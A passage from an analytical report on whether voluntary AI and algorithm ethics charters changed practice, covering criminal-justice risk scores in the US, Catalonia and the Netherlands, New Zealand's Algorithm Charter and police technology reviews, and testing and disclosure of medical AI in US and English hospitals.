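In the United States, courts often use risk scores before trial, when a judge decides whether to release a defendant. The best-known dispute began in 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, produced by a commercial product called COMPAS, through a public records request. Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as their white counterparts to be labelled medium or high risk. The maker replied that a given score meant the same for both groups. Both claims can be true, as the example of the two invented districts shows.

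In April 2019 the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies, researchers and civil society groups, published ten requirements for such tools. It urged jurisdictions to address them before using scores any further. In short, they should:

1. train the tool on data that measures what it is meant to predict;
2. measure and reduce bias;
3. keep separate predictions apart, such as missing court and committing a violent crime;
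4. make predictions easy to interpret;
5. show how uncertain each prediction is;
6. train the people who use the tool;
7. make sure that the tool reflects public policy goals;
8. open the design and training data to outside review;
9. keep the data needed to reproduce a result;
10. take responsibility for monitoring and audits after launch.

The Partnership on AI's ten requirements were voluntary, and legislatures took the firmest steps toward what they called for. A 2019 California law required pretrial agencies to validate their scores by July 2021 and at least every three years after that. The same year, Idaho opened the workings of pretrial scores to public inspection. A state senator had introduced the California bill before the ten requirements were published, so they did not prompt it.

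Risk scores also lost some support. The Pretrial Justice Institute, a reform group that had promoted them for years, withdrew its backing in February 2020 over racial inequity in the data. That November, California's voters rejected a law that would have replaced cash bail with risk assessment. The bail industry had organised the referendum, so the result is weak evidence of what voters thought about algorithms.

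### Catalonia's prison score

Catalan prisons have used a score called RisCanvi since 2009, nine years before the Council of Europe charter. Staff fill in a short screening form or a longer one with 43 risk factors, and the software returns a risk level that can affect decisions about leave and parole.

Two outside groups have examined RisCanvi. Researchers at Pompeu Fabra University in Barcelona used records from the Catalan justice authorities. In 2021 they reported on how machine learning could improve the predictions and how errors differed between groups, such as Spanish and foreign prisoners. Eticas, a Barcelona organisation that audits algorithms, had no access to the system itself. For its 2024 audit, it interviewed people who had dealt with RisCanvi and analysed public data. It concluded that prisoners barely knew about the score, that many staff distrusted it and that it might be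 neither fair nor reliable.

The Eticas audit is better evidence than the Pompeu Fabra work about how the prisons used the predictions, but weaker evidence about the predictions themselves. Neither group could require the justice department to change anything.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer), the state body that checks how the government spends money and carries out policy, had more access and authority than any of these outsiders. It decided on its own to examine algorithms. *Developing an Audit Framework for Algorithms*, by its staff members Meijer-van Leijsen, Verhulst and colleagues, cites growing public debate, media coverage and discussion in parliament. All three intensified after a court in The Hague ruled that SyRI, a fraud detection system, breached European law.

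The government had no set of basic requirements for algorithms, so the auditors wrote one in 2021. The framework's ethical headings are human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explainability with transparency. They closely follow the principles in the European Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, a non-binding document listed in the auditors' bibliography. This is the clearest case here of a voluntary text affecting an audit. The auditors tied each principle to risks they could examine, such as an agency not knowing who can change the code. Other parts of the framework came from privacy law and an international security standard.

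In *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) applied its audit framework to nine government algorithms. It chose them because their risks and effects on the public seemed high, so the results don't represent algorithms across the whole government. The auditors saw the models, but they judged each safeguard from documents and interviews, and rated it effective, partly effective or ineffective. An ineffective safeguard meant a high remaining risk unless the context or another measure reduced it.

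| Algorithm | Met the requirements? | Main problems |
|---|---|---|
| Medical fitness to drive | Yes | |
| Matching traffic fines to addresses | Yes | |
| Checks on welfare payments | Yes | |
| COVID-19 business support | No | Control over who has access |
| Housing benefit | No | Control over who has access |
| State pension | No | Control over who has access |
| Search for earlier registrations of migrants | No | Outsourced without clear agreements |
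| Quality of passport photos | No | Outsourced; agency couldn't see the variables; no privacy assessment |
| Police Crime Anticipation System (CAS) | No | No bias check or privacy assessment; surplus data |

The three systems that passed are technically simple, and both technically complex ones, the photo checker and the police system, failed. The Tweede Kamer's *Lijst van vragen en antwoorden* (2022), a list of questions from the lower house of parliament with the government's answers, says that the photo checker's software checks the size and position of the head and that an official makes the final decision. But the software works partly from contrast between pixels, which could plausibly be less reliable for some skin tones. The agency's contract with the supplier gave it no way to check this.

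The state secretary for digitisation asked officials in each ministry whether the six failing algorithms could responsibly stay in use while the agencies fixed them, and the officials said yes. Several agencies disputed the findings, and the Court called the reactions of the police and the migration department worrying.

### What happened to the police system

CAS estimated where and when crime was likely. According to *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, it divided each police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted recent incidents of a type of crime and the known suspects living nearby. A logistic regression, the same kind of formula as in the invented court, turned the counts into a probability. Police teams saw the riskiest squares on a map.

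The justice minister defended the system in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2022). The auditors had rated 23 of the police's safeguards fully effective, and most of the others existed but lacked proper records. The justice inspectorate had also read the code in 2021 and found it clear. These findings are a fair reply to the suggestion that the police had been careless, but they don't rule out bias, because clear code can still send officers to the wrong streets. Checking for that requires comparing results between neighbourhoods. The minister accepted that indirect discrimination was possible and asked the police to check again.

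She also argued that CAS relied mainly on crimes reported by citizens, so it would not amplify the police's own habits. This argument is stronger for burglary than for drug dealing, which CAS also covered and which residents report less often. The count of known suspects also depends on police work. Later that year, the Tweede Kamer (2022) published the minister's further objection that the auditors had applied the general privacy law, although a separate law governs police data. She conceded that nobody could know whether applying the right law would have changed the result.

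Talks with the auditors led the police to block certain data on arrival instead of removing it later, such as nationality data, which they had been collecting but not using in the calculations. After 2022, they also stopped using neighbourhood statistics such as income and household type. The timing suggests that the audit contributed, although Amnesty International had also been criticising CAS.

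The police phased CAS out from 1 December 2025, three and a half years after the audit. The newspaper NRC reported in February 2026 that they had done so quietly. In the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026), a new minister explained that the police had begun to tighten their internal governance of AI about a year and a half earlier, and that CAS no longer met current standards. The minister added that its exact operational value was unclear, so repairing it was not worth the effort. In the ten years CAS ran, the police apparently never had a good enough measure of success to show whether it worked.

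This was a real change, and the 2022 audit probably contributed to it. The EU's AI Act presumably did too. The minister cited the Act as the reason no further rules were necessary and did not mention a charter.

Press pressure had brought faster change to another police tool, which the Dutch police had used since 2015 to score individuals on their chance of becoming violent. Journalists at Follow the Money found that people of Antillean, Moroccan or Somali background had consistently received higher scores until mid-2017. The police then stopped using the tool, as Erasmus School of Law's *Police cease using algorithm that predicts future violent behaviour* reports. The police had supposedly removed the bias years earlier, but had never evaluated whether the score worked.

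### The swapped formulas

The Dutch probation service uses risk scores when it advises prosecutors and judges, including OxRec, which predicts reoffending. In February 2026 the justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid) reported that OxRec's formulas for suspects and convicted people had been swapped since 2018. In *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering* (2026), the inspectorate calculates that the service misjudged the risk in about a quarter of its recommendations.

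DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) gives a lower figure of 20% and says the service uses the scores in some 44,000 cases a year. It also reports that OxRec used old data about Swedish prisoners, mishandled drug use and left out serious psychological problems. OxRec put the risk too low in most cases, and the service has stopped using it. The service's director could not rule out that some people had left prison too early or received longer sentences because of the error, but thought this very unlikely.

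Researchers had raised an ethical concern with the ministry in 2020, warning that OxRec's use of postcodes could lead to ethnic profiling. The director said the service took the concern very seriously but kept the variables because the evidence at the time supported them. The government now accepts that the inspectorate thinks the neighbourhood and income variables could lead to indirect discrimination (Tweede Kamer, 2026). Meanwhile, the swapped formulas went unnoticed for about eight years. Running a few known cases through the software and checking the results against the published formula would probably have exposed the error in an afternoon.

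The inspectorate had only recently started to supervise algorithms. In the foreword to its full report, *Onderzoek naar het gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, it attributes this to scandals, including the wrongful treatment of families receiving childcare benefits and a discriminatory algorithm at the student finance agency.

Other Dutch scores may have similar undetected faults. In the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 organisations reported 433 past and present AI systems. The organisations had not assessed the risks of more than half of these systems, and only 5% were in the public register. The police used the most, with 23. The auditors warned that organisations have an incentive to classify their own systems as low risk. The AI Act may not cover all of these systems. In *Wat valt onder de AI-verordening*, Bijlsma, Bex and colleagues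 use the example of OxRec to ask whether the Act covers classical statistical models.

### Are the scores better than people?

The case for keeping risk scores is that without them, tired officials would make the decisions from case files. Lawrence Sherman, a Cambridge criminologist who worked on HART, argued that no officer can have seen a hundred thousand custody decisions, but a machine can learn from all of them. The Dutch auditors say that an algorithm's instructions are written down, which in principle makes its decisions easier to inspect than an official's.

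In a two-year pilot, custody officers and the HART model both forecast whether the same people were at high, medium or low risk of reoffending. *Artificial intelligence 'marginally' better at predicting reoffending* (Thompson, 2022) reports that HART was slightly better overall. A team led by one of HART's creators published the result in January 2022, after Durham had dropped the tool. An earlier review had found large discrepancies between the officers' forecasts and the model's. If officers and the model are about equally accurate but often disagree, an officer needs to know when to trust the model, and an overall accuracy figure doesn't show that.

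Stronger evidence comes from a 2018 study of New York City, in which the computer scientist Jon Kleinberg and his colleagues used old bail cases to simulate an algorithm ranking defendants by risk. The algorithm could have cut crime by defendants on release by up to 25% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 42% without more crime. These estimates assume that judges follow the algorithm, and they often don't. The legal scholar Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly when Kentucky made pretrial scores compulsory, and that the rise faded as judges went back to their old habits.

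Dropping a risk score also has drawbacks. In July 2020, the Dutch benefits office stopped using a model that selected applications for manual checks, after the model had failed privacy requirements and the data protection authority had found its use of nationality discriminatory. The office then needed more staff to check claims and could no longer send them first to the applications most likely to contain errors. According to the Netherlands Court of Audit's *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the state pension agency also had more manual work and received fewer warnings of misuse after it dropped a tool for screening care budgets.

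## What did New Zealand's own review of its charter find?

Auditors, journalists and campaigners prompted most of the checks on risk scores in Britain and the Netherlands. New Zealand's government instead promised to review its own charter after a year, and it did so. The Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand covers the whole of government, but New Zealand Police, the Ministry of Justice, the Department of Corrections and the Ministry of Health have all signed it. Stats NZ, the national statistics agency, launched it in July 2020. The text, published on the government site data.govt.nz, commits each signatory to six things:

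1. Transparency: explain clearly how algorithms inform decisions.
2. Partnership: build a Māori perspective into algorithms, in line with the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown.
3. People: consult those who have an interest in an algorithm or feel its effects.
4. Data: understand the data's limits, and identify and manage bias.
5. Privacy, ethics and human rights: have peers regularly review algorithms for unintended consequences, and act on the results.
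6. Human oversight: name a contact, give people a way to challenge decisions, and explain what humans do in them.

The charter is voluntary, and nobody formally monitors compliance. *NZ Government Use Of Algorithms*, a commentary by the law firm Buddle Findlay, traces the voluntary status to an earlier charter on accessible information. Some agencies had said they could not consistently comply with that charter. Officials kept its commitments demanding but made them voluntary, then did the same with the algorithm charter.

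Each agency also decides how far the charter applies to each of its algorithms, using a grid that rates risk by the likelihood and severity of unintended harm. Agencies concentrate on the high-risk algorithms and need not apply the charter to most of their routine rules. An official who judges a harm unlikely therefore also reduces what the agency has promised to do.

### How the review worked

Stats NZ hired the consultants Taylor Fry to review the charter's first year. Data.govt.nz published their findings in December 2021 as the *Algorithm Charter for Aotearoa New Zealand Year 1 Review* (2021). By then 27 agencies had signed the charter. The consultants held 25 interviews of about an hour each, with ten outside experts and the 14 agencies most likely to have high-risk algorithms, one of which they interviewed twice. They also sent questionnaires to other agencies and read internal documents.

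Stats NZ excluded four subjects from the review: the charter's wording, its voluntary status, its restriction to public bodies, and any evaluation of outcomes or value for money. It reasoned that the charter was too new for anyone to measure outcomes, which is fair after one year. The reason for excluding the voluntary status is less clear, and the consultants discussed enforcement anyway.

The review was less independent than an outside audit. Stats NZ wrote and signed the charter, chose the reviewers, and was one of the agencies they interviewed. One of the review's main examples of progress was a stocktake of police algorithms that Taylor Fry itself had carried out earlier that year.

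### What changed in the first year

Most signatories had changed something at least partly because of the charter. They had set up ethics committees, written risk policies, hired staff or drawn up inventories of their algorithms. Some had put lists of algorithms online, and the reviewers' firmest claim about the charter's effect was that most of these lists would not have been published without it. The government had already published a stocktake in 2018, data.govt.nz's *Algorithm Assessment Report*, but individual agencies had rarely published their own lists.

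The review also found signs of change in purchasing and in the systems themselves. Some agencies asked suppliers harder questions about how a model reached its results, and wanted figures on bias. Some chose a simpler model over a more accurate one because staff could oversee it more easily. A less accurate model makes more mistakes about people, and accepting that drawback suggests that some officials took the commitment seriously. But the reviewers named neither the agencies nor the models, so nobody can check whether easier oversight justified the extra mistakes.

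The attribution problem turned up here too. Several other data ethics frameworks were in use at the same time, and some agencies simply folded the charter into procedures they already had. The reviewers admitted that they could not always tell which changes were due to the charter. Officials were less careful later. In a commitment published by the Open Government Partnership, *Transparency and Accountability of Government Algorithm Use*, they wrote that agencies would not have put their algorithms online without the charter, and dropped the reviewers' "in most cases". (The partnership is an international body whose member governments publish plans for becoming more open.)

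### Why hardly anyone complained

Most signatories saw no significant burden in complying, and none said that the charter had stifled innovation. The reviewers attributed this to how few agencies had yet applied the commitments to any particular algorithm. Drawing up an inventory of algorithms takes fairly little work, but checking each one for bias requires specialists, and most agencies had barely started those checks or lacked the staff to do them.

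One agency with sophisticated algorithms had declined to sign because it feared the cost of full compliance. The reviewers thought it might have misread some commitments and overestimated the work. The agency may also have thought harder about the work than some that signed.

Agencies told the reviewers that the risk grid was easy to "game" because each agency rated itself. Some worried that another agency had underrated the risk of one of its key algorithms. Nobody could settle such a dispute, because Stats NZ had no formal role in overseeing compliance and each agency interpreted the commitments for itself. For the partnership commitment, agencies kept turning to the few experts who could advise on Māori data, often without paying them.

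The sixth commitment also fared poorly. Experts told the reviewers that New Zealanders had very little opportunity to get redress for individual decisions informed by an algorithm.

### Three algorithms at the Ministry of Justice

The reviewers held up the Ministry of Justice as an example of transparency. Its web page, *The Algorithm Charter*, describes three algorithms, all in the unit that collects fines and debts:

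- The Task Generator uses a points system to decide which incoming cases staff should handle first.
- Automatic Attachment Orders, in use since 2016, produces a daily list of people from whose wages or benefits the ministry could take money.
- A matching process sends lists of debtors to two other government bodies and a credit reporting agency, which look for newer contact details.

None of them uses machine learning. The ministry rated their risk itself on the charter's grid.

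This helps debtors find out that software may have put their names on the list for deductions, but the ministry reports no change to any of the three tools as a result of the charter. Some matches can also trigger a letter automatically, so a wrong match could presumably send one person's debt letter to somebody else. A published figure for how often that happens would be more useful than a self-assessed rating.

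### New Zealand Police

Police made more changes, but the charter was not the only reason. In May 2020 the press revealed that officers had tried facial recognition software from the American company Clearview AI. Neither the government nor the police commissioner had known, according to the public broadcaster RNZ's *Police promise privacy will be considered when choosing new tech* (2020). Internal police papers show that the commissioner ordered a review of AI and surveillance tools, due to start by 15 May. In July the internal reviewers recommended that the force consider central oversight and a new policy (New Zealand Police, 2020).

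Police signed the charter in late September, and a week later New Zealand Police (2020) announced the new policy and plans for a panel of outside experts. The Clearview affair therefore probably explains the policy better than the charter does, but both contributed to the panel. The announcement linked the panel to the charter, and under the terms of reference that New Zealand Police (2021) published the following May, the panel was to advise on algorithms in line with the charter.

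New Zealand Police's policy *Trial or adoption of new policing technology* has more force than the charter. The 2022 version required staff to get formal approval before trying a new tool or switching on a new function in an old one, and the 2024 version kept that requirement. One of the policy's stated aims is closer alignment with the charter. The policy is a chapter of the Police Manual, so an officer who ignores it can presumably face discipline.

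The stocktake of police algorithms is the change that can most plausibly be credited to the charter. RNZ's *Police using algorithms a huge problem for biases researcher says* reports that police said they had commissioned it to make sure they were not breaching the charter. Taylor Fry found about two dozen algorithms and examined the ten riskiest. Police published the results in July 2021, with the panel's comments.

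| Tool | Status in July 2021 | Problem | Police response at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of which drivers would get into serious trouble on the road within three years | In development | Could carry past bias into roadside stops | Dropped |
| Daily list of the five highest-risk offenders, nationally and by district | In use since 2017 | Not properly updated | General promise of better governance |
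| Screening of young offenders | In use since 2009 | No check of accuracy since 2016 | Promise to look at the gap |

The driver tool is New Zealand's clearest case of a charter helping to end a system. According to the NZ Herald, the project aimed to find links between crash history, criminal offending and traffic offending, and to flag high-risk drivers. It built on an Australian police tool with known flaws in its method. RNZ's *Police drop technology designed to predict motorists* (2021) reports that the panel had warned against the tool, and that Police told the panel it had been dropped on the day the stocktake came out. The panel might well have existed without the charter, because of Clearview, but it would have struggled more to find the tool without the stocktake.

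Giving up a tool that no officer had used yet is easy, though. In *Technology list and panel advice show Police technology policies are working* (2021), the force accepted all of the panel's advice and all but one of Taylor Fry's recommendations, but it announced no change to the two older tools in the table. Mark Evans, a deputy chief executive, told RNZ that nothing in the advice made him think the algorithms had led to disproportionate outcomes. This is weak reassurance, because nobody had checked the accuracy of the youth tool for five years.

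A consulting firm reviewed the panel in May 2023. According to a summary on New Zealand Police's *Expert panel on emergent technologies* page, the panel's advice had improved some proposals and Police had discontinued some development work. The firm found it hard to judge the panel fully because few proposals had gone from development to use. There is no example in the summary of Police withdrawing a tool that officers were already using.

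### After the review

Nine months after the review there was still no plan for acting on it, according to RNZ's *Government's algorithm charter 'okay, could do better'* (2022). In its Open Government Partnership plan for 2022 to 2024, the government then promised a network for signatories, a list of priorities and practical tools. It delivered the main tool, an algorithmic impact assessment, in December 2023. The assessment is a questionnaire about a system's likely harms that an agency completes before using the system. A shorter form helps officials decide whether an algorithm needs the full assessment.

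data.govt.nz left the harder recommendations to a third phase without dates, which "may include" audits, an oversight body, a public register and stronger regulation. The partnership's assessors rated the algorithm commitment low on ambition and moderate on early results. That was respectable by the standards of the plan. The Open Government Partnership's *New Zealand Results Report 2022-2024* (2025) describes progress slowing after a change of government, and Ecclestone (2025), in *Results Report*, commenting for the New Zealand Council for Civil Liberties, called it the country's worst plan so far, with fewer than half its commitments completed.

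The most detailed account of what happened next is an analyst's report, *The Algorithm Charter has yet to develop into the world-class framework*. The analyst sorted the review's recommendations into seven groups and found two complete, the assessment toolkit and the network. Two more had moved forward, mainly through work outside the agencies in charge. For the oversight body, the register and new forms of public participation, the analyst found no public evidence of progress, apart from a promise of a register by 2027. Two years after the toolkit came out, no agency had published a completed assessment. (Canada's directive on automated decisions, by contrast, makes publication compulsory.)

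In December 2025 the analyst also searched every signatory's website for the word "algorithm" and found that only the Ministry of Justice had published its own agency-wide list of algorithms. The 2021 police stocktake doesn't count because consultants wrote it. The search could also have missed pages with another title. But the reviewers had found that several agencies had lists online in 2021, so either some lists had since disappeared or they had never been complete.

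Official sources mostly support the analyst. In July 2026 the new agency that leads on government technology said, in response to a freedom of information request, that it held no register of AI tools and no impact assessments of any kind (Public Service Commission, *Official Information Request*, 2026). Other agencies may have completed assessments and kept their own records. But no central office could say how many assessments there are, although 70 organisations had reported 272 uses of AI in one survey by the Government Chief Digital Officer.

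The planned register may also differ from the one the reviewers wanted, which was a record for the public, updated every year. The Government Chief Digital Officer's *Artificial Intelligence in the New Zealand Public Service Work Programme to 2027* puts "AI registries" in a hub where agencies share resources, with the stated aim of driving AI use. It doesn't mention public access.

### A signatory drops its AI policy

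The Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE), which has signed the charter and runs the immigration service, spent months writing an internal policy on responsible AI. Staff and their union made nearly 90 submissions, some about risk assessment and Māori authority over Māori data. In March 2026 the ministry abandoned the policy without telling the staff it had consulted, Pennington (2026) reported on 4 December in *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended*. The ministry said it wanted to "normalise" AI and manage it through its existing oversight of technology.

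The charter doesn't require a separate AI policy, so this was not a breach. Existing oversight might work better than another document, if people use it. In the same month, though, seven people at the ministry tried using Microsoft's Copilot to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public. The software made things up, and most of the staff who checked the drafts accepted them unchanged or made only minor edits. The police panel had warned in 2021 that "nominal human oversight can offer false reassurance". The ministry is now testing AI agents, which can carry out several steps on their own, on the same letters.

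## Did hospitals test AI more, and did its makers disclose more?

Hospitals, like New Zealand's government agencies, mostly check their own AI. But American hospitals answer a large survey about it every year, and companies that want to sell medical AI in the United States file summaries that the regulator publishes. Researchers can therefore count how many hospitals test their AI and measure how much the makers disclose.

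The health charters called for both testing by hospitals and disclosure by AI makers. Testing depends partly on disclosure, because a hospital that doesn't know how a company defined an illness will struggle to check whether the software detects it.

### Testing in American hospitals

Hospitals' predictive models score a patient's risk of events such as a fall, a return to hospital or sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), usually inside the electronic health record. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* explains why a hospital should test such a model on its own patients. A model's accuracy depends heavily on the data used to develop it, and one that works well in one place can do worse in another.

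The American Hospital Association asks hospitals about AI testing in its yearly technology survey. Paige Nong and colleagues analysed the 2023 answers in the journal Health Affairs in 2025. According to a research brief from the University of Minnesota, where Nong works, 61% of hospitals with predictive models had tested them for accuracy on local data, and 44% had tested them for bias.

Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, who work for the federal office that pays for the survey, compared those answers with the next year's in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (2025). Their 2023 accuracy figure is slightly higher than Nong's, probably because they handled missing answers differently.

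| Hospitals that use predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested only some or a few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most models for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested only some or a few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most models after launch | Not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that did any testing rose only from 80% to 82% for accuracy and from 73% to 74% for bias. The increase in testing came from hospitals that had tested a few models and now tested most of them. That is still an improvement, because patients are exposed to the models a hospital leaves untested.

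Few hospitals report doing no testing, but in 2024, 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested their models for accuracy, and 21% did not know whether anyone had tested them for bias. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's health technology, usually the chief information officer. If that person doesn't know whether the models were tested for bias, any bias test probably has little influence on which models the hospital keeps.

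Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the same 2024 survey for a stricter count. Of 1,752 hospitals with predictive models, 47% did all three checks (accuracy, bias and monitoring after launch) on most or all of their models. For a third of the hospitals, none of the three checks covered most or all of their models.

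Hospitals assess themselves, and nobody verifies their answers. The survey has no questions about how a hospital tested a model, what it found or whether it then changed or dropped the model, so a six-month study counts the same as a quick look at a spreadsheet. The response rate also fell from 58% to 51%. The researchers gave extra weight to the kinds of hospital that reply less often, but this can't correct for hospitals that skipped the survey because they had nothing to report.

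### Rich and poor hospitals

Nearly all of the gain in the national average came from hospitals that belong to a larger group, which Americans call a health system.

| Tested all or most models | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| For accuracy, members of a system | 66% | 76% |
| For accuracy, independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| For bias, members of a system | 46% | 62% |
| For bias, independent hospitals | 30% | 31% |

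The gap in bias testing therefore grew from 16 points to 31 in a single year. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that, in Nong's study, testing was more common at hospitals with higher profit margins and at those that had built their own models. Nong attributes this to better-funded hospitals being able to design models for their own patients and check them in-house, while others buy products "off the shelf" that may not suit the people they treat.

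Part of the gap may come from the wording. The survey question covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system", so a hospital can answer yes if its head office tested the model on patients from another hospital in the system. One decision at head office can also change the answers of dozens of hospitals. Among for-profit hospitals, many of which belong to chains, the same share reported testing for accuracy as for bias, 85% in 2023 and 83% in 2024. It looks as if a few large companies answered for all their sites.

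Independent hospitals were also less likely to have predictive models in their health records: 37% had them in 2024, compared with 86% of hospitals that belonged to a health system. Patients at independent hospitals are therefore less likely to be exposed to an untested model than you would expect from the testing figures alone, but they also miss any benefit a good model would bring.

### Why did testing increase?

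The survey has no question about hospitals' reasons, so nobody can trace the increase to a charter. Chang and colleagues mention the voluntary risk framework that the US standards institute, NIST, published in 2023 as one of several resources now available to hospitals, but they do not claim that it caused the increase.

The rise in testing may have come from the market-leading health-record company rather than from ethics principles. Among its customers, the share that tested most of their models for bias rose from 45% to 64%. Among other companies' customers, that share rose only from 42% to 45%, and accuracy testing fell from 53% to 52%. Principles that anyone can download should have reached both groups, while a testing tool, advice or pressure from the leading company would have reached only its own customers. But large and wealthy hospital systems tend to buy the leading product, and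 they might have increased testing anyway. A binding US rule on disclosing information about the models in health records is another possible explanation.

The evidence of organisational change is better, though it covers only one year. In 2024, two thirds of hospitals with predictive models had a committee or task force specifically for them, and 74% held more than one person or group responsible for evaluation. Many hospitals have therefore reached the second level, a changed organisation. The survey provides no evidence on the fourth level, because it had no question about whether a failed test led anyone to change or switch off a model.

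All these testing figures also cover predictive AI, which is no longer the most common kind in American hospitals. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, report that 77% of hospitals used generative AI in 2025. The most common use, found in 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical notes. The earlier survey asked only about tools built into the health record. By that measure, generative AI use rose from 32% of hospitals in 2024 to 61% in 2025.

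Testing a note-writing tool is harder than testing a risk score. A hospital can check a sepsis score against the patients who developed sepsis, but a consultation has no single correct set of notes. Everson and colleagues say the science of checking generative tools is still emerging.

They also found that the hospitals with the most thorough testing were not the first to adopt generative AI. Among hospitals that did all three checks on most of their predictive models, 40% already had generative AI in their records in 2024 and another 40% planned to add it within a year. Among those that did only one of the checks, 61% already had it. Careful hospitals may have waited, but for-profit chains probably explain some of the difference, since they reported a lot of testing and only about 7% of for-profit hospitals had adopted generative AI.

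### Chest scans in England

A study in England looked closely at what hospitals do before they start using an AI tool. In 2023, NHS England gave 12 regional networks £21 million to buy AI that examines chest X-rays and CT scans. The networks covered 66 of the country's 124 acute hospital trusts, which each run one or more hospitals. Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues (2025) followed ten of the networks in *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*. They interviewed 51 people, observed 57 meetings and other activities, and read 166 documents.

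NHS England expected the tools to be in use from December 2023, but only 24 of the 66 trusts were using them by November 2024, and 43 by June 2025. Each trust had its own imaging software and approval forms, so staff often repeated work that a neighbouring trust had already done.

Some of the delay came from checks that the charters recommend. Local teams tested the software on old scans and ran it in "shadow mode", in which it analyses real patients' scans but nobody acts on the results. Trusts completed data protection and patient safety assessments. Staff had to read each scan themselves before seeing the software's reading, a rule close to what the charters mean by human oversight.

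The NHS code of conduct probably explains little of this. Data protection law and the NHS's binding clinical safety standard account for most of the paperwork, and national funding paid for the project. Hospitals also had obvious reasons of their own to test a cancer tool on old scans before trusting it.

Practice varied more where no law required anything. The evaluators note that trusts had no formal duty to tell patients about the software. Four networks planned posters, leaflets or social media posts, one was considering contacting patients directly, another would explain only if a patient asked, and two had no plans to tell anyone. Nearly every charter includes transparency, so this is a fair test of how well a principle works without a rule behind it, and it worked poorly.

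Monitoring after launch was weak, even though NHS England made baseline data a condition of releasing funds and wanted new figures every six months. Seven networks had trouble supplying them quickly because the data were held in unconnected computer systems. Discussing the evaluation's second phase in Nuffield Trust's *Evaluation of AI in chest diagnostics* (March 2026), evaluator Chris Sherlaw-Johnson was most surprised by how poorly equipped many trusts were to monitor the tools' effects. Sherlaw-Johnson noted that trusts' ability to do this had apparently played no part in choosing which sites got the money.

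The second phase found mixed effects on patients. Where the team could measure it, the software moved about 90% of scans highly suspicious for cancer to the front of the queue. Some trusts then followed up more people and others fewer, and the evaluators could not explain why. The programme lowered costs slightly and improved health by a negligible amount. One trust had to stop using its tool because the supplier went bankrupt.

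LungIMPACT, a randomised trial at five NHS trusts, provides firmer evidence on outcomes. It compared X-rays with and without AI prioritisation. UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust that led the trial, reported in March that prioritisation sped up radiologists' reports but did not significantly shorten the time to a cancer diagnosis. The trial left the rest of the care pathway unchanged, so patients may have waited at the next step. Local checks can still be useful, but a hospital could pass all of them with a tool that doesn't speed up diagnosis.

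### What governments have done with WHO's principles

WHO can't tell hospitals what to do, so its principles depend largely on health ministries. Its European office surveyed 50 of the region's 53 member states in 2024 and 2025. *Is your doctor's AI safe?* (2025) reports that 64% of these countries used AI to help with diagnosis and half had chatbots for patients, but only four had standards for who is liable when AI causes harm.

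Another widely quoted figure, that only 8% of WHO Europe states have a national AI strategy for health, makes governments look less prepared than they are. ICT&health's *Only 8% of WHO Europe states have health AI strategies* (2025) also reports that 66% have a general AI strategy that includes health. More tellingly, it reports that fewer than half had checked their laws for gaps and that monitoring of products after they reach the market was still rare, although WHO's sixth principle is largely about such monitoring.

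Almost 40% of countries have no ethical guidance on AI in health, according to *Govern AI in health before the gaps become irreversible* (Kluge, 2026), a statement by WHO's regional director. The other 60% or so have reached the first level of change, an adopted text, five years after WHO published its own guidance. Some of these texts probably borrow from WHO's, but EU countries could also draw on the AI Act and the Commission's ethics guidelines.

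### What American makers publish

When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets a medical device onto the market, it publishes a summary of the evidence, which the manufacturer supplies. These summaries are the best place to look for an effect of the Good Machine Learning Practice principles, because the FDA helped write the principles and reviews the devices.

The 2021 principles had a small effect on what makers disclosed. Researchers reviewed 1,012 summaries of AI devices dating up to December 2024 and scored each out of 17, with one point for each category of information about how the makers built the model and how well it works. The average was 3.3. Summaries from after the principles scored 0.88 points higher than earlier ones (95% confidence interval 0.54 to 1.23).

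Even that may not be due to the principles, because the study compares two periods without a control group, and the FDA had also published an action plan for AI in 2021. Still, this charter has the most plausible route to influence of any in this report, because a company that needs the FDA's approval has good reason to treat even voluntary advice as a hint about what FDA reviewers will want.

For *Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026), Salih, Díaz and colleagues screened 1,105 summaries from 2021 to 2025 for evidence on six principles from FUTURE-AI, a voluntary guideline on trustworthy AI in health care. Software searched for keywords, and seven researchers then judged whether each passage contained real evidence or only a mention.

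They set aside 586 summaries that had no relevant evidence and based their percentages on the other 519. This makes the makers look better than they are. The figures in the last column are based on all 1,105 summaries.

| Principle | What counted as evidence | Summaries with evidence | Share of the 519 | Share of all 1,105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Stress tests, noisy or varied data | 299 | 58% | 27% |
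| Universality | Tests at several sites or on outside data | 174 | 34% | 16% |
| Usability | Tests with clinicians, fit with their work | 136 | 26% | 12% |
| Fairness | Results for subgroups, steps against bias | 130 | 25% | 12% |
| Traceability | Records of data, versions and checks | 43 | 8% | 4% |
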